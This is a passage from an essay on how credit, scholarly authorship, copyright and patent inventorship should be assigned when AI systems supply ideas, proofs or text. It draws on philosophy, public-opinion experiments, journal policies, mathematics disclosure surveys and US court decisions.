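The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes three replies. Sosa gives Morris partial credit, as a quarterback shares credit for a touchdown pass with his team. Greco also thinks people can share credit, as long as each person's efforts and abilities are "appropriately involved". Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows where the tower is, and adds that being right can be attributable to someone as an agent without being praiseworthy.

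Lackey answers with the case of Fiona, who drives past the only real barn in an area full of fake barn fronts and correctly believes that she has seen a barn. On the view that Lackey attacks, Fiona should get no credit, because she was lucky to look at the real barn. But her good eyesight explains much more of her success than Morris's choice of informant explains of his, so any standard low enough to give Morris credit must also give it to Fiona. Sosa partly agrees, allowing that people in Fiona's position have a basic kind of knowledge.

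We can learn something about coaches from Morris's case without deciding whether all knowledge earns credit. Lackey agrees that a person can deserve some credit for what they learn from others if they chose the source with care, for example by researching a doctor's background before asking for advice. Morris took almost no such care. He would have ignored a toddler, or anyone who said the tower was in France, but he couldn't have told an honest local from a competent-looking liar.

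A lawyer who would notice only an absurd precedent in the coach's brief is in Morris's position. One who looks up every case, and would have caught a subtle misreading, has done much more to make the brief correct, even if the coach made no mistakes this time. Picking a good coach deserves little credit by comparison, because when everyone knows which few systems are the best, choosing one of them takes almost no discernment.

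Credit may also depend on how common coaches are. In earlier work, Greco gave credit to whichever factor stands out most in the explanation of a success. Unusual factors stand out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tiger wanders into the lobby of a Manhattan apartment building, and we say that the tiger caused the panic, even though people wouldn't have panicked if they didn't fear tigers. If only one student in a class has a coach, the coach is the obvious explanation of why that student's chapter is the best. If the whole class has the same coach, the coach can't explain why one chapter is better than the others, but something its author did might. So if everyone had a coach, individuals could regain some credit, though only for the difference between their work and everyone else's.

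### Choosing, directing and judging

A coached person can argue that they deserve credit because they chose the problem, directed the work and decided what was good enough to keep, all of which takes skill. This is often true, but these choices may account for less of the result than the person thinks. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) examines how people and AI systems shape a goal together during a conversation, by breaking the goal into requirements and tracing where each came from. In the summary given by *When No One Owns the Judgment*, AI may have little influence on the overall direction but a larger role in lower-level requirements and small decisions, and users don't always recognise this role.

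Small decisions can account for much of a work's quality. A student may choose a chapter's topic and main question, while the coach decides which objections to answer, how to define the central term and which example to lead with. The rigour an examiner admires in the chapter may then come mostly from the coach's decisions.

Judging the output counts as a contribution only if the person would have rejected a worse one. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment usually chose whichever of two defensible methods the agent favoured. A skilled person can therefore review every decision and still largely follow the coach's preferences, though this doesn't show that the analysts judged badly.

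Perhaps the difficulty has only moved elsewhere. Danaher and Nyholm consider this objection and compare a professional runner with an amateur. The professional may find each race easier, but only after years of training. A lawyer who can spot a weak argument in seconds also did the hard work earlier. For the chemist, the difficulty moved from thinking of a molecule to making and testing it. Scripter allows for such changes and calls them "achievement swaps", in which people lose one achievement and gain another.

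Danaher and Nyholm answer that the new effort may be pointless or may go into something less valuable than before. An Uber driver no longer has to look for passengers but may have to drive longer hours to make a living, which is hardly a greater achievement. Some of the lawyer's new work is like this, because nobody would have to check for invented precedents if the coach didn't invent them. The chemist's laboratory work is different, since without it nobody would know that the molecule works.

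In many cases a coached person does deserve credit, but for choosing, directing or judging. We praise editors for editing a great novel without thinking that they wrote it. A chemist can deserve full credit for a synthesis and hardly any for the idea behind it. Presenting skill at directing as skill at thinking of the argument is a problem, especially if the reader wants to know whether the person could think of the next one.

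### Where the rest of the credit might go

If the student deserves little credit for the coach's argument, perhaps the coach deserves the credit. Kieval, a philosopher, argues that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol meets all of Bradford's essential criteria for an achievement, and that the achievement belongs to the AI itself. But Bradford grounds the value of achievements in distinctively human capacities, so Kieval concludes that some achievements might lack that value.

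It is hard to say whether an AI makes an effort in Bradford's sense. Von Kriegstein complains that Bradford says little about what effort is and sometimes writes as if it always involves overcoming some inner resistance. A program can search for a long time, but we have no clear way to tell whether it has any such resistance to overcome.

Credit involves standing and reward as well as admiration. In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue that ChatGPT is not an author because it has no knowledge, beliefs or intentions, and cannot assert or promise anything or take responsibility for its texts. Someone who rejects some of these claims for newer systems might still doubt that an AI could use a prize or a promotion. We can admire a machine's proof, as we admire a move by AlphaGo, without thinking we owe the machine anything.

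The company that built the coach deserves credit for building it, but its engineers aren't the source of every good argument it produces, just as AlphaGo's designers didn't choose its moves.

If the coach repeats an idea from its training text that we can trace to one historian, the historian deserves credit for it, just as they would if the student had read their book. Usually, though, the argument depends slightly on each of millions of texts. The people who wrote them did not know about the thesis and had no beliefs about how their writing would affect it, so they did not cause the argument competently in Bradford's sense. They deserve credit for what they wrote, but that does not give them a small share of the credit for every later use of it.

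Some of the credit may therefore belong to nobody. Shapley shares must add up to 100%, but the praise we give contributors doesn't have to add up to what one person would have earned for producing the same result alone.

### How people judge a blogger who used AI

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested how members of the public assign credit and blame. They ran the same experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore between July and September 2023, and kept data from 1,802 people in samples representative of each country by age and gender. They registered the design and two predictions in advance.

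Each participant read one story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. In some versions, Robin uses a standard language model such ​as ChatGPT. In others, the model is personalised with extra training on Robin's past writing. In the control version, Robin writes the post by hand, using information from the internet. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation, and the participant rates how much credit or blame Robin deserves, from 0 to 100.

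The table shows how the average rating changed, in points. The figure in brackets is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of ratings within them. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Country (participants) | Credit: standard model v. no AI | Credit: personalised v. standard | Blame: standard model v. no AI | Blame: personalised v. standard |
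|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (448) | −18.5 (0.74)* | +14.3 (0.58)* | +11.4 (0.67)* | +1.8 (0.11) |
| United States (463) | −24.7 (0.96)* | +17.6 (0.68)* | +5.5 (0.33) | −2.7 (0.16) |
| China (603) | −11.8 (0.59)* | +5.1 (0.26) | −3.1 (0.20) | +5.3 (0.34)* |
| Singapore (288) | no data | +17.6 (0.68)* | no data | +3.7 (0.18) |

A programming error spoiled the control versions in Singapore. In the other three countries, Robin got much less credit for a useful post after using a standard model than after using no AI. Blame for a harmful post did not fall significantly in any of the three, and it rose in Britain. These results roughly fit the asymmetry, though the British rise goes slightly beyond it. But Earp and colleagues registered predictions only about personalised and standard models, so the comparison with no AI was exploratory.

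Participants in every country also gave Robin more blame for bad posts than credit for good ones. But this gap also appeared when Robin used no AI, and Earp and colleagues warn that ratings of credit and blame may not be comparable because they come from different scales. Comparing how each rating changes when Robin uses AI is a better test. Even then, a difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist, and the American figure for blame is in the direction of more blame for using AI. Robin is also careless in every version, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people would blame someone who had checked the post properly.

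Personalisation restored most of the lost credit in Britain and the United States, where Robin's rating with a personalised model was not significantly below the rating for writing by hand. Chinese participants did not give Robin significantly more credit for using the personalised model. They gave somewhat more blame, but that difference was no longer significant after Earp and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology. Any extra blame may arise because people assume a personalised model's mistakes come from errors or biases in the user's own past work.

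Some participants said that the personalised model's output was Robin's own work because Robin's writing had trained it. This reasoning is open to question, because extra training on someone's writing may change the style more than the facts, and the post was good because of its useful facts. Also, if past writing earns Robin credit for a new post that Robin merely skimmed, then the strangers whose writing trained the standard model should get some credit for its posts.

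### Helpers, jurors and what the ratings show

Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin, but Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, also asked about the helper. They gave 602 people a scenario in which a human author gets a low, medium or high amount of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. Ratings of the author's authorship, creatorship and responsibility depended on how much help the author had, but not on whether it came from a person or an AI. But participants rated the AI helper lower than a human who gave the same help.

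Together, these results look like an achievement gap in people's judgments. Replacing a human helper with an AI lowers the helper's rating without raising the author's, so people give less recognition overall. The results also complicate the idea that getting help leaves a person's responsibility unchanged, because how responsible people held the author depended on how much help the author had. But nothing had gone wrong with the novel, and people might answer differently if it had libelled someone.

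A newer experiment more directly challenges the blame half of the asymmetry. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged a single scenario about a user and an AI system. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45, and the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the outcome. So people don't always leave the blame with the human. But the study had no version without AI, so we can't tell whether the AI's presence reduced the user's blame or just gave people something else to blame as well. The two blame ratings add up to more than 100, which suggests participants were not dividing a fixed amount between them.

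When people have to divide responsibility, their answers depend partly on which parties they can blame. In the mock-juror experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), many participants blamed an AI system. When the experimenters removed the AI from the list of parties who could be at fault, its share often went to the user, the victim or both, even though the victim had done nothing more than before.

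None of these ratings can establish what anyone deserves. People could be wrong about desert, as they could be about whether a prison sentence is fair, and a majority in one country may disagree with a majority in another. But desert depends partly on what people think, because credit is partly a social practice. If nearly everyone came to treat a personalised model as an extension of its owner, using one might become a normal way to earn standing. The reasons behind a rating also matter, and a rating based on control is better evidence of desert than one based on a dislike of AI. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) found that people considered the quality of a contribution, their own values and the technology involved. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people considered originality, effort and control.

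The ratings are a more reliable guide to the credit and blame a coached person will receive than to what they deserve. Someone who admits to using a standard model can expect less praise for good work but no less blame for bad work. Earp and colleagues warn that this could discourage people from using AI or from admitting that they did.

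## Authorship of publications that an AI largely produced

Some of the credit for a coached result may belong to nobody, but a journal still needs to name an author. Readers assume that the named author did a substantial part of the work and will answer for it if something is wrong. Before AI, the people who did the work could usually answer for it too. If an AI coach supplies the idea, the analysis and the text, the named author may contribute little beyond a promise to answer for them.

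### Two conditions for one byline

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) wrote the definition of authorship that many journals use. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets out four criteria:

1. The person contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
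3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

An author has to meet all four criteria. Criteria 1 and 2 are about contribution, and criteria 3 and 4 are mostly about accountability. People who meet only some of them go in the acknowledgements, as do those who only raised the money, supervised the research group or helped with the writing.

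The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, published its position on AI in February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. COPE (2023) excludes AI tools from authorship and holds the human authors fully responsible for their manuscript, including any parts that an AI produced. The American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and the London Mathematical Society also bars AI authors in its *Artificial Intelligence*. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January, but it did not change its four authorship criteria to suit papers that an AI largely produced.

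Some coached papers fit the criteria easily. The chemist who made and tested the coach's molecule acquired the data, so a paper about the drug can carry the chemist's name even though the idea came from the coach. The student who wants to turn the coached thesis chapter into an article is a borderline case, because the student chose the topic and collected the sources but didn't think of the central argument. It is much harder to find an author when someone pastes a famous open problem into an AI system and gets back a complete proof. The AI did the work in criterion 1 and the drafting in criterion 2, but it can't be accountable. The person can review and approve the proof and agree to be accountable, but contributed almost nothing of substance. Neither meets all four criteria, so the paper has no author under a strict reading.

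ICMJE doesn't draw that conclusion. It holds humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI, but that doesn't settle who wrote the paper. A journal can avoid the problem by reading criterion 1 broadly, since ICMJE doesn't define "substantial" and choosing a problem is arguably part of conceiving the work. Hurshman and Porsdam Mann argue in roughly this way about senior authors. But a reading broad enough to cover a one-line prompt would also count anyone who suggested a problem to a colleague as an author.

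Another option is to give up one of the two conditions. Sven Nyholm, who described achievement gaps with Danaher, keeps the condition of contribution. Interviewed by Miller (2026) in *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines*, he argues that the less a person does and the more the AI does, the weaker the person's claim to be the author. He doesn't think the AI is an author either, so some texts will have no author, which he says "might be fine".

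Bjerre (2026) argues in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* that an author is the person who can answer for a text and need not be its only origin. The essay begins with an argument on Danish television, where the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg that he had not written his autobiography himself because he had used AI. Bjerre disagrees with her reasoning and holds that AI does harm only if it erodes our ability to understand, evaluate, redirect and answer for the work. A signature is therefore not enough for Bjerre, and someone who submits a proof they can't follow may also fail this test.

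### Why an AI can't sign

The publishers argue that an AI can't be an author because an author must be able to take responsibility for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, and an AI can't take responsibility for anything. COPE adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

The strength of this argument depends on which part of accountability we consider. Current AI systems can do a good deal of the explaining and correcting. A model that produced a proof can often explain what a lemma is for and repair a gap that a referee has pointed out, perhaps faster than the person who submitted the paper. But it has no job, reputation or licence to lose if the paper is retracted. If asked to accept responsibility, it may well write that it does, but no one could hold it to that statement.

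The legal reasons are weaker, because a legislature could remove them by giving AI systems some kind of legal status. Legal status alone wouldn't give a model anything to lose. There is also a practical reason to keep AI systems off the byline. If a model could be an author, its human co-authors could blame it for an invented source, and readers would have nobody to hold responsible.

The argument shows that the AI shouldn't sign. People sometimes take more from it, but it doesn't establish that the human who signs instead contributed enough, or understands enough, to be an author.

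### Answering for a proof you can't follow

Mathematicians had to face this problem in 2026 because AI systems began to produce complete proofs of major results. In June, a working group of sixteen academics published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). The declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University the previous September. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

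The Declaration states that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community" and that mathematicians should give neither to automated systems. If they use AI in published research, the human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of the arguments and for complete and accurate citations. The working group's starting point is a value it regards as characteristic of mathematics, that specific authors take credit for a discovery and responsibility for its correctness.

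An author who doesn't understand a proof can be blamed if it fails, but can't explain or correct it. If a referee asks why step 40 follows from step 39, the author can withdraw the paper, or pass the question to the AI and paste back its reply. The reader could have asked the AI directly.

ICMJE's criteria require less understanding than this objection does. Authors don't have to understand every part of a paper, as long as they can identify which co-author is responsible for each of the other parts, so a statistician and a surgeon can publish together without understanding each other's work. But this assumes that some human understands each part, which may not be true when an AI coach is involved. Criterion 4 itself requires only that authors ensure that someone investigates and resolves any questions, so an author who can't follow a proof could meet it by hiring an expert.

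A formal proof also changes what an author needs to understand. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line per second. Nobody needs to read them all to be confident in the result, because Lean has checked every step. A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. These tasks are much smaller, though not trivial. The Leiden working group says formal proofs can mislead in the translation between a computer's version of the mathematics and a human's.

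The objection is therefore right about explanation but only sometimes about correctness. If there is a formal proof, a mathematician can responsibly vouch that the theorem is true without being able to explain why. If there is only an AI's prose, someone who can't follow the argument has no good basis to vouch for the theorem or the explanation. Lacking an explanation matters more in mathematics than in some other fields, because mathematicians want a proof to show why a result holds as well as that it does.

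The consequences may not deter people either. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of Kretschmer's 42 assigned papers were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. One had received positive scores from experts who read the polished opening pages and did not notice that the later proofs had no substance. In another case, the authors confirmed that an AI had written the entire paper and that they had never read it, although they were formally accountable for every line. They were testing whether it could get past human referees, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their model. Kretschmer reports that authors who broke the conference's AI policy rarely faced any discipline.

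### Papers that nobody understands yet

In September a group of mathematicians proposed separate rules for papers that an AI largely produced. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies to a survey about OpenAI's announcement that it had many results whose details it had not yet released. A clear plurality of respondents supported the recommendations, though people who answer such a survey may feel more strongly than mathematicians in general.

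The group restates the traditional norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. This standard is stricter than ICMJE's. If at least one mathematician fully understands an AI-generated result, that mathematician follows the usual practice of posting the paper, submitting it for peer review and giving talks about it.

If nobody understands the proof, the recommendations assign duties to the AI company and don't require anyone to pose as the author. The company should search the literature and cite the papers that introduced the ideas, even if its model reached those ideas independently. It should have the proof rewritten in the style of a normal paper, formalise it as far as possible and deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. For each result, it should publish the model's name, the prompts,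 a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also say how it chose the problem and, for a large release, how many problems of similar difficulty the models failed to solve.

The company also has to help pay for people to understand the result, with independent non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money. Soon afterwards, in October, the Simons Foundation launched a partly similar fund, a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI contributed cash and computing. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, notes that the companies are therefore helping to fund the standards the community will use to govern the companies' own tools.

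I think release should be separate from authorship, because a company can do most of what the group asks even if no one there understands the proof.

 The result becomes public with enough detail to check, and whoever later explains it can earn credit for the explanation.

### Companies and models on the byline

*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, published in Quanta Magazine in November 2026, reports that OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. In February of that year, four physicists tried a compromise by posting a paper with a fifth author, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, who signed "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in *What does generative AI mean for science?*.

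Of the three options, naming Claude as an author tells readers the most about who contributed what. If the model found the proof, a byline with only human names may mislead readers about where it came from. But naming Claude breaks COPE's rule against AI authors, and a reader who finds a mistake still needs a person or a company to write to.

A company byline avoids several of COPE's objections. A company is a legal entity, so it can declare a conflict of interest, license a text and pay damages for its mistakes, and it has a reputation to lose. But a company name doesn't identify a person who can explain the proof. ICMJE accepts group names on a byline only if the group clearly identifies the members who can take credit and responsibility as authors, and OpenAI's name alone doesn't identify them.

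A proxy like Weil gives readers a name, but under ICMJE's rules nobody can be an author on someone else's behalf. The proxy can sign as an author only if their own contribution is enough to qualify, without counting the model's.

Some mathematicians also worry that crediting AI companies may displace people who did real work. Students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems, with computing credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. Several thousand people signed an open letter against it, partly because they feared that AI companies would "take credit for the effort of talented undergrads", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Both companies left the project, and the organisers changed its aim to finding new proofs of old results.

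The repair of OpenAI's own papers raises a similar question. Its 6 October release included proofs of two versions of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space it takes to turn a needle around. Torres reports that later that month, a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog invited specialists to annotate and revise the company's write-ups, which had incomplete citations and unclear proofs. Someone who makes a 50-page proof readable may do more for human understanding than the person who prompted the AI. Yet the ICMJE recommends that people who only help with writing be acknowledged rather than listed as authors. That rule makes sense when the authors already understand the work, but much less sense when the person rewriting it is the first to understand it.

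Credit is also due to earlier mathematicians whose ideas a model reuses without naming them. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, compares a model trained on a conversation to a person who forgets the conversation and then "independently" rediscovers the idea. Juhász wants to keep proper attribution separate from complaints about competition, since mathematicians were scooping one another long before AI. Because AI tools are weak at citation, the Leiden working group says that authors must make an active effort to find the sources that made a result possible, and must state in the paper if they can't find them.

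Juhász is less attached to human discovery than the Declaration's signatories are. People may value a human proof as they value handcrafted goods, but Juhász sees no clear reason why the public should consider a purely human solution better than an AI-assisted one. This view is compatible with giving credit only to humans.

### How many papers disclose AI use

A statement in the paper can show what the AI did if the byline can't. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, counted such statements for *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026). The count covered every new paper in classical analysis and representation theory that appeared between 14 and 18 September on arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before peer review.

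| What the paper stated | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI use | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI use for language, typesetting or figures only | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI use for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| Total | 152 | 100% |

The count covers one week and two fields, and it relies on what authors reported. De Bie thinks a third probably underestimates the real use of AI for mathematics. Assuming every statement was true, the real share could be anywhere from 35%, if none of the papers without a statement used AI for the mathematics, to 91%, if all of them did. The 67 papers with a statement can't narrow that range much, because people who used AI have more reason to write one.

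De Bie also wrote to all the papers' authors, around 300 people, asking them to add a statement on AI use or improve the one they had. By the time of the report, 33 replies had arrived. Several promised to add a statement in the next revision, while some refused on principle to name the model they had used. Disclosure has probably become more common since then. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's article on authorship, compared with 40% in De Bie's sample that reported AI use of any kind.

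### What a useful disclosure contains

Journals agree that authors should disclose their use of AI. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the ICMJE asks authors to say which tool they used and for what purpose. They should report help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with data or analysis in the methods section. At the *American Journal of Political Science*, Reiter and Berinsky's *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (2026) asks for the specific tasks AI was used for, both in the manuscript and in a questionnaire at submission.

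De Bie recommends that authors name the models they used and the sections or lemmas the models helped with, and say whether the models explored ideas, proved results or reviewed the text. Few readers would be satisfied with "We used AI to improve the paper." Even "proofreading" can be unclear, because it could mean checking a proof or just its grammar, and checking the proof is a much larger contribution. Authors should also disclose money from AI companies and priority access to their models. Those who used no AI should say so, since readers otherwise can't tell whether they used none or didn't disclose it.

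In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Sophie Huiberts argues that saying a certain model proved Lemmas 1, 2 and 3 assigns credit but doesn't describe a method. Mathematicians have never needed methods sections because they all worked in much the same way, by reading, thinking and talking at a whiteboard. Now that their methods differ, Huiberts thinks a paper should have a full section on how its authors used the model, which could easily fill a page.

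Guo would not count anything that standard tools can reproduce toward a paper's merit. Guo prefers a disclosure that lists the AI's functions, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, and would normally omit the product's name to avoid advertising it. This worry about credit is reasonable, but readers need to know the model and version to repeat the work or judge its reliability. Naming a telescope in an astronomy paper also gives its maker some publicity, and astronomers seem to accept that.

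A disclosure would be even more useful if it said who understands what. An author might write that a model proposed the key construction in Lemma 3, that one named co-author has checked the proof by hand and can explain it, and that Lean has verified the computer-generated appendix but nobody has read it. Readers would then know whom to ask about each part and which parts no human can answer questions about. This takes little extra work, since authors should already know who is responsible for each part, but they should write the disclosure from a log rather than from memory.

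Kretschmer argues that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosure soon. SODA already required disclosure, but its policy was vague, and only a few of the honest authors gave enough detail to be useful. Kretschmer gives a better example at the start of the essay, naming the model, listing its jobs, which included finding legal precedents, recalling words from their definitions and helping with the bibliography, and stating that a human wrote all of the text.

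People who submit papers they haven't read can also lie about how they made them, which is the obvious weakness of a mandate. Kretschmer doesn't claim that disclosure will solve every problem. But under a mandate, failing to disclose breaks the rules, so an editor no longer has to decide whether the authors meant to mislead anyone. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* already warns that journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. COPE's 2025 guidelines list undisclosed AI involvement among the misrepresentations that justify a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Springer, one of the largest academic publishers, told the board of a journal De Bie serves on that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

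Disclosing AI use may still hurt honest authors. RheumNow, a news site for rheumatologists, reports that disclosure rates in medical publishing are very low and that some authors don't disclose because they fear biased editorial reviews. The fear is plausible, given how much credit the blogger in Earp and Porsdam Mann's experiment lost by using a standard language model. But credit differs from trust, and a referee who can read the whole proof has better evidence than a blog reader. A referee might even trust a paper more if its authors say exactly which steps a model supplied and how they checked them.

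Voluntary disclosure makes this disadvantage worse, because only those who disclose face it. If every paper must include a statement about AI use, admitting to it no longer makes an author stand out, and a referee has less reason to hold it against them. This is another argument for mandatory disclosure, although it holds only if most people tell the truth.

### Copyright

Copyright law uses the word "author" for a different purpose. It means the person whose original expression a work contains, and who therefore usually owns the right to copy it. The author doesn't have to vouch for the work's accuracy, and a book full of errors gets the same protection as a reliable one. Copyright doesn't cover ideas, so it can protect a particular write-up of a theorem but not the theorem itself.

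US law has long assumed that an author is human. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim on Authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that So Yeon Kim defends that premise with John Locke's theory of authors' rights and a comparison with other legal traditions, including East Asian ones. In the leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, naming his AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court pointed out that the Act ties the length of protection to the author's life and provides for heirs, neither of which makes sense for a machine. A year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

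Thaler's case left open how much a human has to do to count as the author, because he had named the machine as sole author and the court refused to consider his later argument that he was the author. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the output to make the user its author, even if the prompts are long or revised many times. A prompt conveys the user's idea, and the system determines how that idea is expressed. But using AI as an aid doesn't remove protection from what a person creates. A user can have copyright in changes they make to the output, in a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material, and in their own text or drawing if it remains visible in the output.

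*Allen v. Perlmutter* tests that view of prompts. Jason Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture made with Midjourney, an image generator, and said he had entered at least 624 prompts to get it. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because he would not give up his claim to the parts the AI had generated. Allen sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024, arguing that his prompting made him the author. US copyright doesn't reward effort without original expression, so his hours of work are not enough, and he needs to show that the expression in the picture came from him.

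The two kinds of authorship can therefore go to different people. A mathematician who finds the decisive idea and lets a coach write the paper has a strong claim to scholarly authorship, but may own no copyright in the AI's sentences. A specialist who completely rewrites one of OpenAI's proofs may own the copyright in the new wording, but under ICMJE's criteria might only be acknowledged. This could also be a problem for publishers, many of which ask authors to transfer or license the copyright in a paper. If an AI wrote most of the text, the authors may have less copyright to transfer or license than the publisher expects.

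## Inventorship when the AI proposed the invention

A patent has to name whoever had the idea, whereas copyright belongs to whoever supplied the expression in a work. In the chemist's case, the coach had the idea first. The chemist's months of laboratory work would easily earn a place on a scientific paper, but they may not make the chemist an inventor. If the patent names the wrong people, the company can lose it.

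### What conception requires

The leading US case on conception is *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears nearly all US patent cases. In October 1984, a scientist at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome picked AZT, a known compound, for tests against two mouse viruses of the same family as HIV. AZT did well, and by 6 February 1985 the company had drafted a patent application on using it to treat AIDS, with dosages and instructions. But nobody had yet tried it on HIV. The company sent a coded sample to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose scientists found later that month that it worked against HIV.

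Two makers of generic drugs, Barr and Novopharm, argued that the NIH scientists were co-inventors because the company could only hope its idea would work until the scientists ran their test. The court disagreed for five of the six patents. Conception is complete once the idea is so clear in the inventor's mind that putting it into practice takes only ordinary skill, without extensive research. The inventor doesn't have to know or even believe that the idea will work, and the reasons for choosing it are irrelevant. Finding out that it works is part of "reduction to practice", which means making the invention or carrying it out. The NIH scientists had rare skills, but they used them to confirm an idea that was already complete.

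To conceive a new chemical, a person must know both its structure and a workable way to make it. A goal, such as finding a drug that blocks a certain protein, is not enough. The court also recognised that an inventor sometimes has no definite idea until an experiment succeeds, for example when the answer comes from trial and error. Inventors need evidence besides their own word, preferably a document written at the time.

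The sixth patent covered using AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. The court sent that patent back for further proceedings because the company's scientists might not have thought of this effect before an NIH study of patients revealed it. Even if other experts would have found the effect obvious, the named inventors had to have thought of it themselves. Judge Lourie dissented on this point, comparing the result to treating pain relief with aspirin as one invention and aspirin's pain-relieving mechanism as another.

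Several people can share a conception. In *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a dispute over an artificial lens for the eye, the Federal Circuit gave three conditions that each joint inventor must meet:

1. They contributed significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention.
2. Their contribution was not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention.
3. They did more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

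A joint inventor can therefore supply one part of an idea while someone else supplies the rest. It matters a great deal whether a person can still be an inventor when an AI coach supplies the rest.

### Two sets of instructions to examiners

Stephen Thaler, who failed to register copyright in a picture made by his AI in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, also filed two US patent applications naming an AI system called DABUS as the only inventor. Holland & Knight (2026) describe the copyright and patent disputes as parallel. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a natural person can be an inventor, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Thaler had said that DABUS invented on its own, so the Federal Circuit did not decide whether a human who invents with an AI's help can get a patent.

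The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has given its examiners two different answers. In February 2024 it told them to apply the Pannu factors to the human as if the AI were a colleague, although the application could not list the AI as an inventor. Nixon Peabody's *Patent inventorship requires “significant contribution” by human* (2024) explains that at least one human had to make a "significant contribution" to each claim. Giving the AI a problem was not enough, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be. Recognising the value of the AI's output, or owning or supervising the system, did not necessarily make someone an inventor, but conducting a successful experiment with the output might.

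In November 2025 a new director withdrew all of the earlier guidance. Under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), there is "no separate or modified standard for AI-assisted inventions." The Pannu factors for joint inventorship apply only between humans, so they don't apply when one person works with an AI. The examiner instead asks "whether that person conceived the invention under the traditional conception standard". AI systems may generate ideas, but the Office compares them to laboratory equipment and research databases and calls them "tools used by the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention".

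Lawyers generally read the new guidance as friendlier to applicants. Rich and Borella (2025) expect examiners to be more flexible, though they note that both versions rest on the same court decisions and that the law had not changed with the administration. Taken literally, however, the new test is stricter. Under the 2024 guidance, a person could supply part of the idea and the AI the rest. Now a person working alone with an AI must have "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", meaning every feature that defines it. The new test is easier to satisfy only if the person can acquire that knowledge by reading the AI's answer.

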